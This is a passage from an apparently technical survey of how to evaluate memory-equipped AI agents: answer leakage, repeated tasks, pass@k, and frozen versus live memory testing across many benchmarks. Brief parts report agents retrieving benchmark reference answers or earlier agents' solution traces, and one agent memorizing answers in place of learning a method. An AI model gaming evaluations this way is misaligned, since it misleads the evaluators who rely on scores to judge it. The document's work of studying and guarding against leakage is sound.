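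An evaluator can't inspect everything an agent might reach on the open web. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of search agents, found that some agents retrieved a benchmark's reference answers and others reached the published solution traces of earlier agents. If an agent saves what it finds in memory, one such search can supply answers for many later tasks.

### When feedback becomes a leak

A memory can contain the exact answer to a later question without being a leak. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, saved pages that a web agent had visited and later asked a model questions with and without each saved page. On a scale from 0 to 1, having the page raised scores by 0.33 more on questions it answered than on matched questions it didn't. Memory is supposed to help in this way, just as an agent that saw a project's budget should be able to answer a question about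 it later.

Yang, Yan and colleagues never gave the later question to the program that wrote the memories. If they had, the program could have saved the answer to that specific question, and any gain in score would have shown only that a model can pass on information it was given.

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) defines a leak as information about the target task that wouldn't be available for a genuinely new task. By this standard, the refund amounts in MERIT are legitimate memories, because the customer would have to tell the agent about them anyway. A benchmark label is a leak, since no customer sends the official answer after each ticket. *SelfMem* (2026) applies a similar rule while its agent builds memory. The agent can learn from tools and its surroundings, but it doesn't receive correct answers, scoring rubrics, held-out labels or a judge's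 decision on each question.

According to *Glasseek*, an agent may reasonably use published benchmark material in everyday work, where the user only wants a correct answer, but not in a test of whether the agent can find the answer itself.

A customer who corrects the agent is a harder case. Suppose the agent offers to refund $70 for the toaster, and the customer replies that she is owed only $40 because she has already received $30 for the kettle. The agent pays $40 and saves a note to check for earlier refunds on the same order. The note is a legitimate memory because she knows the amount from her bank statement and customers sometimes write such messages. If the note helps with another customer's order next week, the agent has learned something useful.

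The score on the toaster ticket itself is less clear, because the agent reached the right amount with help. The evaluator can record the agent's first offer and its final payment separately. This credits the agent for accepting a correction without treating the result as its own work.

If a language model plays the customer and has the official answer in its instructions, it might write exactly the same message. But it can correct every mistake, including ones that a real customer wouldn't notice or mention. For example, a real customer who is owed $40 may well keep quiet if the agent offers her $70.

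Suppose an agent gets 40 of 100 refunds wrong, 20 too high and 20 too low. If real customers report 60% of the low refunds and none of the high ones, the agent receives 12 corrections. A simulated customer with the official answers supplies 40, including 20 for overpayments that nobody would have reported. In real use, all 12 corrections would be for refunds that were too low, so the agent might learn to be too generous. The simulated test would not reveal this problem, and it would overstate how quickly the agent improves.

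An evaluator can avoid this by basing the customer's instructions on what the customer would know: what she bought, what was broken and what she has been paid. For example, she can mention the price of her toaster, but she shouldn't be able to quote an internal refund policy she has never seen. The instructions should also specify which mistakes she would report, and the evaluator should finalize the instructions before seeing how the agent behaves.

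An agent may also have good reason to doubt a correction. Mishra and Mishra ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 customer-support episodes per memory type, in which customers changed the refund amounts. Given full transcripts, it succeeded on 75% of the dependent tasks, while the three models in the main experiment succeeded on all of them. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was the customer's word. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct. Counting every such refusal as a failure favors agents that believe whatever a customer tells them.

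### EvoWeave's rules for learning during a test

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoWeave*, let agents learn from the test tasks themselves but kept the official scores out of memory. EvoWeave saves reusable steps, such as finding a contact or sending a message, along with the conditions each step needs. Zhu and colleagues ran it and the memory systems they compared it with under the same rules:

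- Every run starts with an empty memory store, and no experience passes between models or benchmarks.
- The agent takes the tasks one at a time, in the order in which the benchmark released them, and can use what it saved in all later tasks.
- It never attempts a task twice.
- The official scoring program runs after the episode ends, and its result never reaches any system's memory.

Some memory systems need to know whether an episode succeeded. A language model judges this from the record of what the agent did and saw, and every system uses the same judge with the same instructions. The judge can be wrong, so an agent may save a failed method as a good one. An agent in real use would face the same risk, since it rarely gets an official score either.

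On AppWorld's Normal test set, three models completed an average of 44.92% of tasks without memory and 51.91% with EvoWeave. On the harder Challenge set, the average rose from 23.01% to 27.99%. The individual models gained 4.9, 7.0 and 9.1 percentage points on the Normal set, where their scores had standard deviations between 2.8 and 4.6 points. Zhu and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

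The rules keep official answers and scores out of the store, so the agent can't reuse them. An agent could still copy a useful value from one task to another, but another result from the same study makes that a less likely explanation for the gain. EvoWeave replaces specific names and values with placeholders in the experience it shares between tasks. A simpler system that retrieved entire past workflows averaged only 46.59% on the Normal set. If copied values had produced most of the gain, the simpler system should have done at least as well as EvoWeave. However, it also put about four times as much text into the context, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. The rule against repeating a task also doesn't exclude tasks that closely resemble each other.

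### OpenSkill's substitute tests

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) has an agent that can't see the true tests build substitute tests from public facts to check whether its saved skills work. The agent prepares skills for a particular task and then uses them on that same task, so a single leaked test could spoil the result.

The process starts with the task's instructions and input files. One web search gathers background knowledge for writing the skills. Another looks for facts that can be checked independently, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, the expected range of a measurement, or a small example with a known result. Before each search, a program removes the benchmark's name from the query so the agent is less likely to find the benchmark's own pages.

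A separate model session then writes up to 60 substitute tests from those facts and the task's rules. It can inspect the files that the skill produced but not the skill's code or the reasoning behind it, which makes it less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. If a substitute test fails, the agent receives a report and revises the skill, up to three times. The true tests and solutions stay outside the container where this happens. After the last revision, Yan and colleagues score the skills with the true tests in five fresh attempts.

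With Claude Opus 4.6, average success on SkillsBench rose from 25.5% without skills to 43.6% with them. The substitute tests were only a rough guide to the true ones, agreeing with them on 60.7% of 84 tasks, while always predicting failure would have been right on 51.2%. Skills passed the substitute tests on 69% of the tasks, but 43% of those passes were false. In about half of the false passes, the skill passed most of the true tests but failed a few. More revision doesn't necessarily help, because a skill can become fitted to the substitute tests. On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, the score was 82.7% with a limit of three rounds and 78.0% with a limit of ten.

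Yan and colleagues acknowledge one exception to the separation from the true tests in their own audit. When the verifier returns to write deeper tests, a single pass-or-fail bit from the true tests enters the process. This bit can't reveal an expected value, but it can expose a false pass and keep the agent working when it would otherwise have stopped, so the claim to use no feedback from the true tests is slightly too strong.

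A search can also find a copy of the task posted under another title, even if the benchmark's name is removed from the query. *Glasseek* filters search results as well as queries, so it can catch a known source of answers that a harmless query happens to find.

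## How repeated and near-identical tasks raise scores

A benchmark can become easier as it goes on because later tasks repeat earlier ones, even if no official answer ever enters the agent's memory. Tasks can repeat in three ways, and each lets the agent reuse something different. Suppose the support agent has already refunded a cracked $30 kettle.

| Repetition | The next ticket | What the agent can reuse | What a success shows |
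|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | The same customer, kettle and order, restored to their starting state | The answer, "refund $30" | The agent can find and repeat a saved answer |
| Same template, new values | Another customer with a cracked $55 blender | The procedure: get a photograph, look up the price, refund it | The agent saved a method that works on more than one ticket |
| New task, same skill | A customer who was charged twice for delivery | The habit of checking the order's payment history before paying anything | The agent can use what it learned on a problem that looks different |

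An agent that saved only "refund $30" fails the blender ticket, so changing the values shows whether an agent saved an answer or a method. The blender ticket can't show how widely the method applies, because an agent with a perfect script for damaged goods may still not know how to handle the delivery charge.

### What repeats add to an average

Let p be the success rate on tasks unlike any the agent has seen, q the rate on repeats, and d the share of tasks that are repeats. The average score is

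(1−d)p + dq

Suppose 30% of the tasks are repeats (d = 0.3), and the agent solves 40% of new tasks (p = 0.40) and 90% of repeats (q = 0.90). Its score is then 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.55. The repeats have raised the score by d(q − p), or 15 percentage points, above the agent's success rate on new tasks.

Repeats can also change a ranking. A second agent that solves 48% of new tasks but only 60% of repeats scores about 0.52 on the same test. It ranks below the first agent, although it solves more of the new tasks.

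Repetition alone doesn't raise q above p. If an agent saves its answers and copies them without learning which were right, it repeats its mistakes along with its successes, so q equals p. If it learns only which answers were right, it can reuse those and try the other tasks again. At p = 0.40, with independent attempts, q is then 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64. Reaching 0.90 requires something more, such as a better method developed between attempts or the correct answer shown after the task.

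The value of d depends on what the evaluator counts as a repeat. If 100 tickets come from 20 templates with five sets of values each, none is an exact repeat, but 80 follow a template the agent has already seen. Checking identifiers can miss both exact repeats and repeated templates, just as it missed the shared answers in the audit by Grynets and colleagues. The evaluator can avoid choosing one definition by publishing separate success rates for first appearances, exact repeats and repeated templates.

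### Retries and pass@k

A retry is the plainest kind of repeated task. Evaluators usually score retries with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. The evaluator makes n attempts, counts the c that succeed, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formula treats every group of k attempts as equally typical, which is reasonable only if each attempt is an independent draw from the model, an assumption that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out.

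Suppose an agent that keeps notes makes ten attempts and succeeds only on the last three, after working out what was wrong. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, the pass@k formula gives 92%. But the agent failed all of its first five attempts, and its eighth attempt depended on what it had learned from the previous seven.

For an agent with memory, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₖ)

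where pᵢ is the chance of succeeding on attempt i after failing all the earlier ones. If every pᵢ is 0.3, three attempts give 66%. If the notes help and the chances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 79%. If the notes commit the agent to a wrong idea and the chances are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 43%. Even in the harmful case, the figure has risen from 30% to 43%, because success within k attempts can never fall as k grows. As with the robot arm's repeated episodes, the evaluator needs a second curve from an agent that gets the same number of attempts and keeps nothing.

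That second curve has to be measured rather than calculated from the average score. Bai and colleagues gave an agent without memory five attempts at each of 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It answered 36% correctly on the first attempt and 50% within five. With 0.36 as the success rate, the pass@k formula predicts 89%. This is too high because the formula holds for one question at a time, and there were many questions the agent almost never got right.

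### Reflexion and the plain retry

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) made retries with memory a standard experiment for language agents. It used 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent might have to find a spatula in a drawer. If the agent kept repeating an action with the same result, or took more than 30 actions, it wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. The harness then reset the house, and the agent tried the same task again with up to three of its latest reflections in context.

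Over 12 consecutive attempts, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks. This total counts every task it solved at least once, so it isn't comparable to a score from single attempts. Shinn and colleagues also tested the right comparison, an agent that reset and retried without writing reflections. That baseline agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts and finished 22 percentage points behind Reflexion.

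They also reported 91% "pass@1" on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. The agent tested its drafts against its own unit tests and revised them before submitting, so one attempt meant one submission, possibly after several drafts. The "pass@1" label is defensible because the true tests stayed hidden, but the agent did more work per problem than a model that answers once.

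Reflection's advantage over plain retries has not held up well. On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues found that an agent retrying without reflection never correctly answered a question it had failed at first. When Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, the agent using plain retries went on to answer 14 of 64 failed questions correctly, and the agent that always saw its reflections finished at 49%, one point below plain retries. On ALFWorld, with six attempts, the agent that always saw its reflections reached 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for plain retries.

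Reflections and plain retries nearly tied on ALFWorld, but they often solved different tasks. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retries missed, and it missed 13 that plain retries solved. Bai and colleagues also tested an agent after randomly hiding the reflections before a quarter of the later attempts. It reached 81.3%, although its final lead over plain retries could have been due to chance. As with the WebShop goal, a mistaken reflection can keep the agent from finding a different route by accident.

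A study of software repair shows how much of a gain can come from the retry itself. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini 75 real bugs in Python projects. Of 449 first attempts, 268 succeeded. They then retried each of the 181 failures from the original code, once with no memory and once with each of four kinds of record. The plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. The best record, a written lesson combined with extracted test results, fixed 9.9 percentage points more, but none of the four gains was statistically significant. Success within two attempts rose from 60% to 72% without memory, and to 76% with the best record. An evaluator who compared only 60% with 76% would attribute 16 points to memory, when at most 4 came from it.

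Some of those 4 points may also have been specific to the tests. Ye and colleagues later ran each project's full test suite and found that agents shown the earlier test results more often broke other tests that the real fix passes.

Memory can matter much more when its contents are good. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that on 231 long tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 22.5% of the time in one attempt, 25.1% with a plain retry and 53.7% with a retry that had helpful memory. In contrast, *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) describes retries of failed screw puzzles with the history cleared, kept or rewritten as a structured account. None of the 126 retries in its two experiments completed the puzzle. Repeating a task that the agent is unable to complete does not show whether memory helps.

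### Learning from failures alone

A retry can show that an agent corrected a mistake, but not whether the correction helps on other tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They tested three frameworks that keep the model's weights fixed: ReasoningBank saves written lessons, SkillOpt edits a skill document, and Evo-Harness revises the guidance that the harness supplies. They used ten models, though not every model ran in every framework, and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, WebArena-Verified and τ²-Bench-Verified, which has the agent serve a simulated customer.

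For each model, Zhao and colleagues built a stream of tasks that the model had already failed three times without any saved experience. The agent started the stream with an empty memory. Only failed episodes could change its memory, and neither the agent nor the program updating the memory saw a score. After each update, the agent got one more try at the tasks that had led to the update. At intervals, the researchers also froze the memory and tested the agent on a fixed set of held-out tasks.

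When agents retried the WebArena-Verified tasks they had failed, they solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of them. Results on the held-out tasks were mostly flat or worse. The WebShop figures below are average scores out of 100, and the others are success rates.

| Environment | Framework and model | Held-out result at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Verified, forum | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-4B | 25.93% | 7.41% |
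| WebArena-Verified, forum | ReasoningBank, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.56% | 48.15% |
| WebArena-Verified, shop administration | ReasoningBank, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.83% | 47.83% |
| WebShop | Evo-Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.06 | 23.79 |
| WebShop | SkillOpt, GLM-5.1 | 27.40 | 27.70 |
| WebShop | SkillOpt, Qwen3.5-27B | 21.64 | 32.18 |

Results from any single row are uncertain because the forum had only 27 held-out tasks, and the fall from 55.56% to 48.15% is a difference of two tasks. The pattern across models and frameworks is stronger evidence. The clear exception to it is Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, but SkillOpt had an advantage over the other frameworks because it accepts an edit only if the edit raises the score on a separate validation set. The agent never saw those scores.

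The recovery rates may even overstate how much the agents learned. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, three times in the selection and once in the stream. It then has a 10% chance of succeeding on the next try without having learned anything.

Zhao and colleagues read through the saved experience to find out why it didn't transfer. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It used 20 steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, walked away from it and ran out of steps. It then saved a lesson praising its search and recommending that future agents finish all containers of one type before starting another, although this method had caused its failure. Such errors were common, but correct lessons also transferred poorly because they were too closely tied to the steps of the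 task they came from. When the researchers kept only lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents recovered more of their failed tasks, but in four of five configurations the held-out score still ended no higher than with no experience.

Agents that learned from successful episodes improved much more on held-out tasks. However, they learned from a different stream, made up of tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, so the difference in improvement may be partly due to the choice of tasks.

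### Same values, new values

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts exact repeats and repeated templates into one sequence. Its 32 computer tasks have replaceable values, such as a search term or a file name. In one type of sequence, the agent does the same task three times and then twice more with new values. In another, the agent does a task, then three unrelated tasks, and then the first task again, either unchanged or with new values.

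Most of the agents already succeeded on these tasks, so Jiang, Ma and colleagues tracked how many tokens each one used. The averages below, in thousands, are for the easy tasks.

| Agent | First time | Third time, same values | New values, first set | New values, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198.7 | 63.6 | 96.0 | 139.8 |
| Claude Code | 252.0 | 99.7 | 171.5 | 104.8 |
| Codex | 128.7 | 115.3 | 107.2 | 157.8 |
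| Hermes | 355.9 | 226.7 | 234.1 | 298.6 |
| OpenClaw | 1,905.1 | 1,118.7 | 868.7 | 897.5 |

GenericAgent cut its use by 68% on exact repeats. On tasks with the same template but new values, its average use was 41% below the first attempt, so about three fifths of the saving carried over. A test made only of exact repeats would have overstated how much the agent had learned about that kind of task.

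The sequence doesn't precisely measure how much carried over, because no agent did the new versions with an empty memory. Four of the five agents used more tokens on the second set of values than on the first, despite having more experience. The second set may have been more work, even though expert reviewers had judged the versions equivalent.

OpenClaw's results are harder to interpret. Jiang, Ma and colleagues describe its improvement as false, and the median task did change little between the first and third times, but the average fell by 41%. Their stronger evidence comes from the sequences with unrelated tasks in between. OpenClaw's median use was 13.1% lower than before when the original task returned unchanged, but 22.2% higher when it returned with new values. In individual cases, they found that OpenClaw sometimes memorized the answer to a task and had no method for solving it when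 the values changed.

### Rerunning a task with its own skills

In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) have an agent complete one of 100 office, coding or data tasks, write skills based on that run, and then redo the same task in a fresh workspace with the same input files. They state that this does not test transfer to related tasks. It also gives the agent an advantage on the second run, because the material for writing the skills includes the grading details from the first.

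Even so, the gains were small. In the nanobot harness, MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 90.97% to 94.50%, GPT-5.4 stayed at about 96%, and Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 56.45% to 54.33%. Three other combinations of harness and model fell to about 1% or less, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro in nanobot, which had scored 77.77% without skills. None of the three had produced any skills after their first runs, so bad advice in the skills can't have caused the drop, and some other part of the procedure must have failed.

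A control experiment on four tasks also raises doubts about the gains. GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.24% without skills, 58.28% with skills it had written before starting, and 74.08% with an empty skill file. Peng and colleagues attribute the last result to the different instructions, the fresh context and chance, any of which could also account for a gain of a few points from real skills. Four tasks run once each are too few to support a stronger conclusion, but the result does show that tests that rerun a task need a comparison in which the saved material is blank.

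### EngramBench: shared skills without shared solutions

*EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests repetition in which tasks share only a skill. It has 30 learning tasks and 13 transfer tasks, all software projects. The transfer projects share no code or business rules with the learning projects, but they require some of the same engineering. In one learning project, the agent repaired a billing ledger whose reports left out corrections. A transfer project about creators' rights also needs records that stay consistent after corrections, although none of the billing code would work there.

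Tan and colleagues matched requirements in every transfer project to events in the learning histories. Without that overlap, a low score could mean either that the agent had failed to learn or that it had nothing relevant to learn from. The design also guards against making the later projects so similar that an agent could copy old code.

The published results cover four of the 13 transfer projects. GPT-5.5 worked on each project three times in each of four configurations, for a total of 48 runs. The main comparison was between runs with no skills and runs with 20 skills distilled from the learning projects. The score was the share of hidden checks that the finished software passed.

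| Project | No skills | 20 skills | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscrowGuard | 18.52% | 33.33% | +14.81 |
| MeterSettle | 76.42% | 80.49% | +4.07 |
| FlagFoundry | 46.34% | 47.15% | +0.81 |
| CapacityLease | 47.83% | 46.38% | −1.45 |
| All checks | 46.63% | 51.25% | +4.62 |

The percentages are consistent with 519 checks per configuration, of which the agent passed 242 without skills and 266 with them. EscrowGuard accounts for 20 of the 24 extra passes. The combined score on the other three projects rose by only one point. The score on CapacityLease fell slightly, even though the learning histories included a repair to the kind of expired-lease recovery it required. Tan and colleagues explain that a general principle doesn't supply the exact code, so the model can have the right design and still implement it incorrectly.

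The amount of experience behind the skills didn't predict the score either. The researchers removed about 70% of the text of the learning histories, including key debugging records, and distilled another 20 skills from what was left. These scored highest, at 52.60%. With only three runs per project, their lead of seven checks over the full set is probably noise, and the main gain of 24 checks may be noise too.

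Average coding time fell from 189 minutes without skills to 84 with the full set and 92 with the set from the reduced histories. When the researchers cut the full set down to three basic skills, the average rose to at least 191 minutes. Skills from unrelated projects seem to have saved this agent a lot of trial and error without making its software much more correct.

### One program for a hundred puzzles

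The Game of 24 is a hard case for any rule about repetition. Each puzzle gives four numbers, such as 7, 7, 8 and 11, and asks for an expression that uses each once and equals 24, here 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). No two puzzles have the same numbers, so a saved answer to one won't solve another. But a short program can solve any puzzle in the set by trying every order of the numbers, choice of operations and placement of brackets, which is at most 7,680 expressions.

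*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 of these puzzles in a row, along with a way to run Python code and a memory that they rewrote as they went. The models never saw correct answers. GPT-4o solved 10% with ordinary instructions, 19% with the full instructions and an empty memory, and 99% with memory. It wrote a search program early in the sequence, saved it and used much the same code from then on.

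One reading is that this is real tool-making, of a kind an employer would value. GPT-4o identified the structure the puzzles shared, wrote a general solution and kept it without being told it was right. The rise from 19% to 99% shows the value of keeping the solution, because both agents could write code and had the same instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same opportunity but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose only from 12% to 14%.

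On the other reading, the test contains only one problem, which is to write the program. The puzzles after that belong in the same-template row of the table at the start, with d near 0.99 and q near 1. The score then depends on how many puzzles the evaluator includes. Suppose an agent solves no puzzles by hand and has a 10% chance of writing the program at each puzzle until it succeeds. With no change in ability, it will average 41% on a sequence of 10 puzzles, 91% on 100 and 99% on 1,000.

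Both readings are right. The result is good evidence that GPT-4o could make a tool and reuse it, but poor evidence about how often it would do so, since one sequence contains one discovery however many puzzles follow. It is no evidence that memory made GPT-4o better at problems in general, and other results in the same study count against that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 varied graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 57.1% both with an empty memory and with the version of memory that had reached 99% on the puzzles. On engineering questions, it did slightly worse with memory than with ordinary instructions. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that their method works best when the tasks share a structure. Today's stronger models would probably write the program at the first puzzle, so memory would add little.

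An evaluator can keep the same puzzles but correct the inference by counting templates instead of puzzles. Twenty templates with five puzzles each would give the agent 20 chances to make a tool. The first puzzle from each template would measure how well the agent handles a new kind of puzzle, and the other four would measure whether it kept what it found.

### Real work also repeats

A defender of repetitive tests can reply that they resemble the job. Support departments handle the same few complaints all year, and a company that buys an agent cares how the agent handles the tickets the company will get. On this view, 0.55 is the realistic score in the earlier example, because 0.40 leaves out the work the agent does best.

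The reply holds if the test repeats tasks about as often as the job does. If 30% of the company's tickets are repeats, 0.55 is the right forecast, but if only 5% are, the forecast should be about 0.43. Repeat rates will differ between buyers. If an evaluator publishes p and q separately, each buyer can use their own d instead of relying on a single average based on the benchmark's repeat rate.

The job also has to repeat in the same way. A benchmark usually resets before an exact repeat, so the kettle is cracked and the order unrefunded again, and paying $30 is still right. If the same customer writes to a real company about the same kettle a week later, the company has already paid her, and an agent that repeats its saved answer pays her twice. Most repetition in real work is more like the blender ticket, with a new customer and a new price, so the rate for familiar templates with new values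 usually matters most to a buyer.

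## Testing with memory frozen or still changing

An agent with memory may handle the same support ticket better on Friday than on Monday, so its success rate depends on when the evaluator measures it. In a live-stream test, the memory keeps changing while the agent does the scored tasks. In a frozen-memory test, the evaluator stops updates to the memory at a chosen point and measures what the agent can do with it.

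### The two procedures

A live-stream test uses the same tasks for learning and scoring:

1. The evaluator fixes the order of the tasks and puts the agent in a stated starting state, usually with an empty memory store.
2. The evaluator prepares the environment for the next task, as the persistence rule requires.
3. The agent attempts the task and can read anything in its memory.
4. The evaluator scores the result.
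5. The agent updates its memory, using only the feedback that the rules allow.
6. The agent moves on with the updated memory, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the stream ends.

A frozen-memory test needs a separate set of held-out tasks:

1. The evaluator pauses the stream at a checkpoint, say after 50 tickets, and waits for any background saving to finish.
2. The evaluator copies the entire agent state and records a hash of every file.
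3. For each held-out task, the evaluator makes a new working copy from that master copy and prepares a fresh environment.
4. The agent attempts the task from its own working copy.
5. The evaluator scores the result and deletes the working copy, along with anything the agent saved in it.
6. After the last task, the evaluator confirms that the master copy's hashes haven't changed. The stream can then resume from the master copy.

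Let sₙ be the agent's state after n tasks. A frozen-memory test estimates the success rate of an agent that starts every task from sₙ. A live stream of N tasks averages over the states s₀ to s₍N−1₎, because each task starts from the state the previous one left. Suppose the support agent's chance of success rises steadily from 40% on the first of 100 tickets to 70% on the last. Its live-stream score is about 55%, which is its average performance while it was learning. A frozen-memory test after the last ticket gives about 70% on equally hard tasks, which reflects what the agent had learned by the end.

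Frozen-memory tests are also easier to run. No attempt affects another, so the evaluator can run them all at once and the pass@k formulas apply again. A test can combine frozen and changing memory, as the study of learning from failures did when it paused its streams to test held-out tasks. EngramBench gave its agent a fixed set of skills for the transfer projects.

### What "read-only" has to cover

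Reading can change an agent's memory, so blocking the save command isn't enough to freeze it. If the software ranks notes by how often or how recently the agent used them, every search updates a counter or a date. The note about photographs may then rank first on the fortieth held-out ticket only because the agent opened it on the previous 39. If the system lets old notes expire, its memory changes even when nobody reads it, so the evaluator also has to hold the system's clock at a fixed time.

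Caches can carry information between held-out tasks in the same way. Skill files also need protection, because an agent may repair a script while using it, and the repaired version would then help with the next task. The same goes for settings, instruction files and background jobs that merge or summarize notes.

Making the files read-only is one solution, but it can change the agent's behavior. An agent that tries to save a note and gets an error may spend several steps looking for another place to put it, and a memory system that can't update its counters may stop working. Separate working copies of the memory avoid both problems. The agent can write a to-do list and consult it later in the same task, as it would in normal use, and the list disappears at the episode boundary. Copying a folder isn't enough if the notes are in a database on another server, because every working copy would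 share that database. The evaluator can check for this kind of sharing by running one held-out task first and last, several times each, and comparing the results.

### Deployed and continuing evaluation

Robotics researchers separated these two kinds of test before language agents were common. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied simulated robots that had to learn with almost no resets, so a robot practicing closing a door also had to learn to open it. These robots learned by changing their networks' weights rather than by saving notes, but the measurement problem is the same.

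Their first measure, deployed evaluation, depends on how well the robot would do if training stopped. Let πₜ be the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the robot has learned by step t, J(πₜ) the total reward it can expect when it starts the task from the normal starting state, and π* the best possible policy. The measure adds up the shortfall over the whole of training, so lower is better:

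D = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)]

The second, continuing evaluation, is the average reward that the robot actually collects while it learns, where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the expected value:

C = lim₍h→∞₎ (1/h) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ]

After every 10,000 training steps, Sharma and colleagues estimated the first measure by running the current policy ten times from the starting state. They kept these attempts out of the training data, as in a frozen-memory test. The second measure corresponds to a live-stream score.

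The two kinds of test can disagree completely. The table compares standard reinforcement learning with two methods designed for learning without resets. FBRL alternates between doing a task and undoing it, and R3L pushes the robot into unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Method | Final policy when deployed (maximum 1) | Average reward per step while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | Standard | 0.00 | 0.373 |
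| Close a door | FBRL | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| Move a mug to a target | Standard | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Move a mug to a target | R3L | 0.96 | 0.001 |

On the door task, the standard method collected about as much reward as FBRL during training but never succeeded when deployed. Sharma and colleagues explain that the standard method rewards a robot for reaching the goal and staying there, so the robot gets little practice at starting again. They conclude that good results during training don't necessarily carry over to deployment. R3L showed the reverse on the mug task, where it earned almost no reward while learning but its final policy nearly always succeeded. A fourth method, VaPRL, did well on both measures on the door task, earning the most reward during training and scoring 0.94 when deployed.

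### Three benchmarks with live streams

*Evo-Memory* turns ordinary datasets into streams, in which the agent searches its memory before each answer and updates it afterwards. One method, ReMem, lets the agent prune and reorganize its memory as it works. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReMem succeeded on an average of 78% of tasks in four simulated environments, compared with 49% for a baseline called History. On question answering and single-step tool use, ReMem raised the average score only from 0.54 to 0.58.

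The researchers also plot the cumulative success rate against the number of tasks completed, but they warn that a single curve means little. It can rise because the later tasks are easier, so it is more useful to compare it with a baseline on the same tasks in the same order. A cumulative curve is also slow to show a drop in performance. If an agent succeeds on 70% of its first 80 tasks and 30% of the next 20, the curve still ends at 62%. A frozen-memory test near the end could detect the drop immediately.

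Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, run tasks strictly one after another in three environments: databases, an operating system and a knowledge graph. The evaluator removes each task's tables or container afterwards, but the agent carries forward complete records of its most recent successes. The researchers varied the number of records from 0 to 64. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

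| Past successes in context | Database | Operating system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 43% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% |
| 32 | 77% | 42% |
| 64 | 78% | 44% |

More experience helped on the database tasks, but on the operating-system tasks the benefit disappeared beyond 16 records. Some models did worse with any experience. For example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 82% of the database tasks without it and between 71% and 77% with it. The exact figures are uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 61% with 16 records instead of 75%. This kind of memory has a fixed limit, so a frozen copy would contain only the latest few successes, and copies made on different days could perform quite differently.

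*EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 memory methods, using tests with memory frozen and tests with memory still changing. In the latter, the agent updates its memory after every episode and starts with an empty memory for each new group of related tasks. On one set of 50 tool-use tasks, keyword search over past episodes raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 36% to 88%. On another, the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* lowered it from 54% to 14%.

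The benchmark has 884 knowledge questions in 120 groups, so about one question in seven starts with an empty memory. The researchers conclude that memory helps with hard questions and can hurt with easy ones. On the hardest third of the groups, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0% without memory and 13.0% with the best memory method. On the easiest third, it scored 52.1% without memory and at most 50.0% with it.

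However, they sorted the groups by DeepSeek-V3.2's score without memory, so the hard third will include groups where the model was unlucky, and the easy third groups where it was lucky. The exact zero suggests that the published baseline comes from the run they used for sorting. If so, a second run without memory would probably also score higher on the hard groups and lower on the easy ones. The evaluator needs that second run before attributing the change to memory.

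In a separate transfer test, Wang and colleagues built a memory in one environment and froze it for use in another. Memory transferred more reliably between tool-use environments than between types of household task. Because the test both changes the environment and stops the learning, comparing its scores with those from tests where memory keeps changing can't isolate the effect of freezing.

### Sixteen training tasks and 86 untouched ones

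Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, used separate tasks to develop a memory and to test it. They divided the 114 retail tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench into three sets before any learning began. A second agent read the failures on 16 training tasks and proposed changes to the memory. Results on 12 screening tasks helped decide whether to accept a change. They kept the other 86 tasks for the final test.

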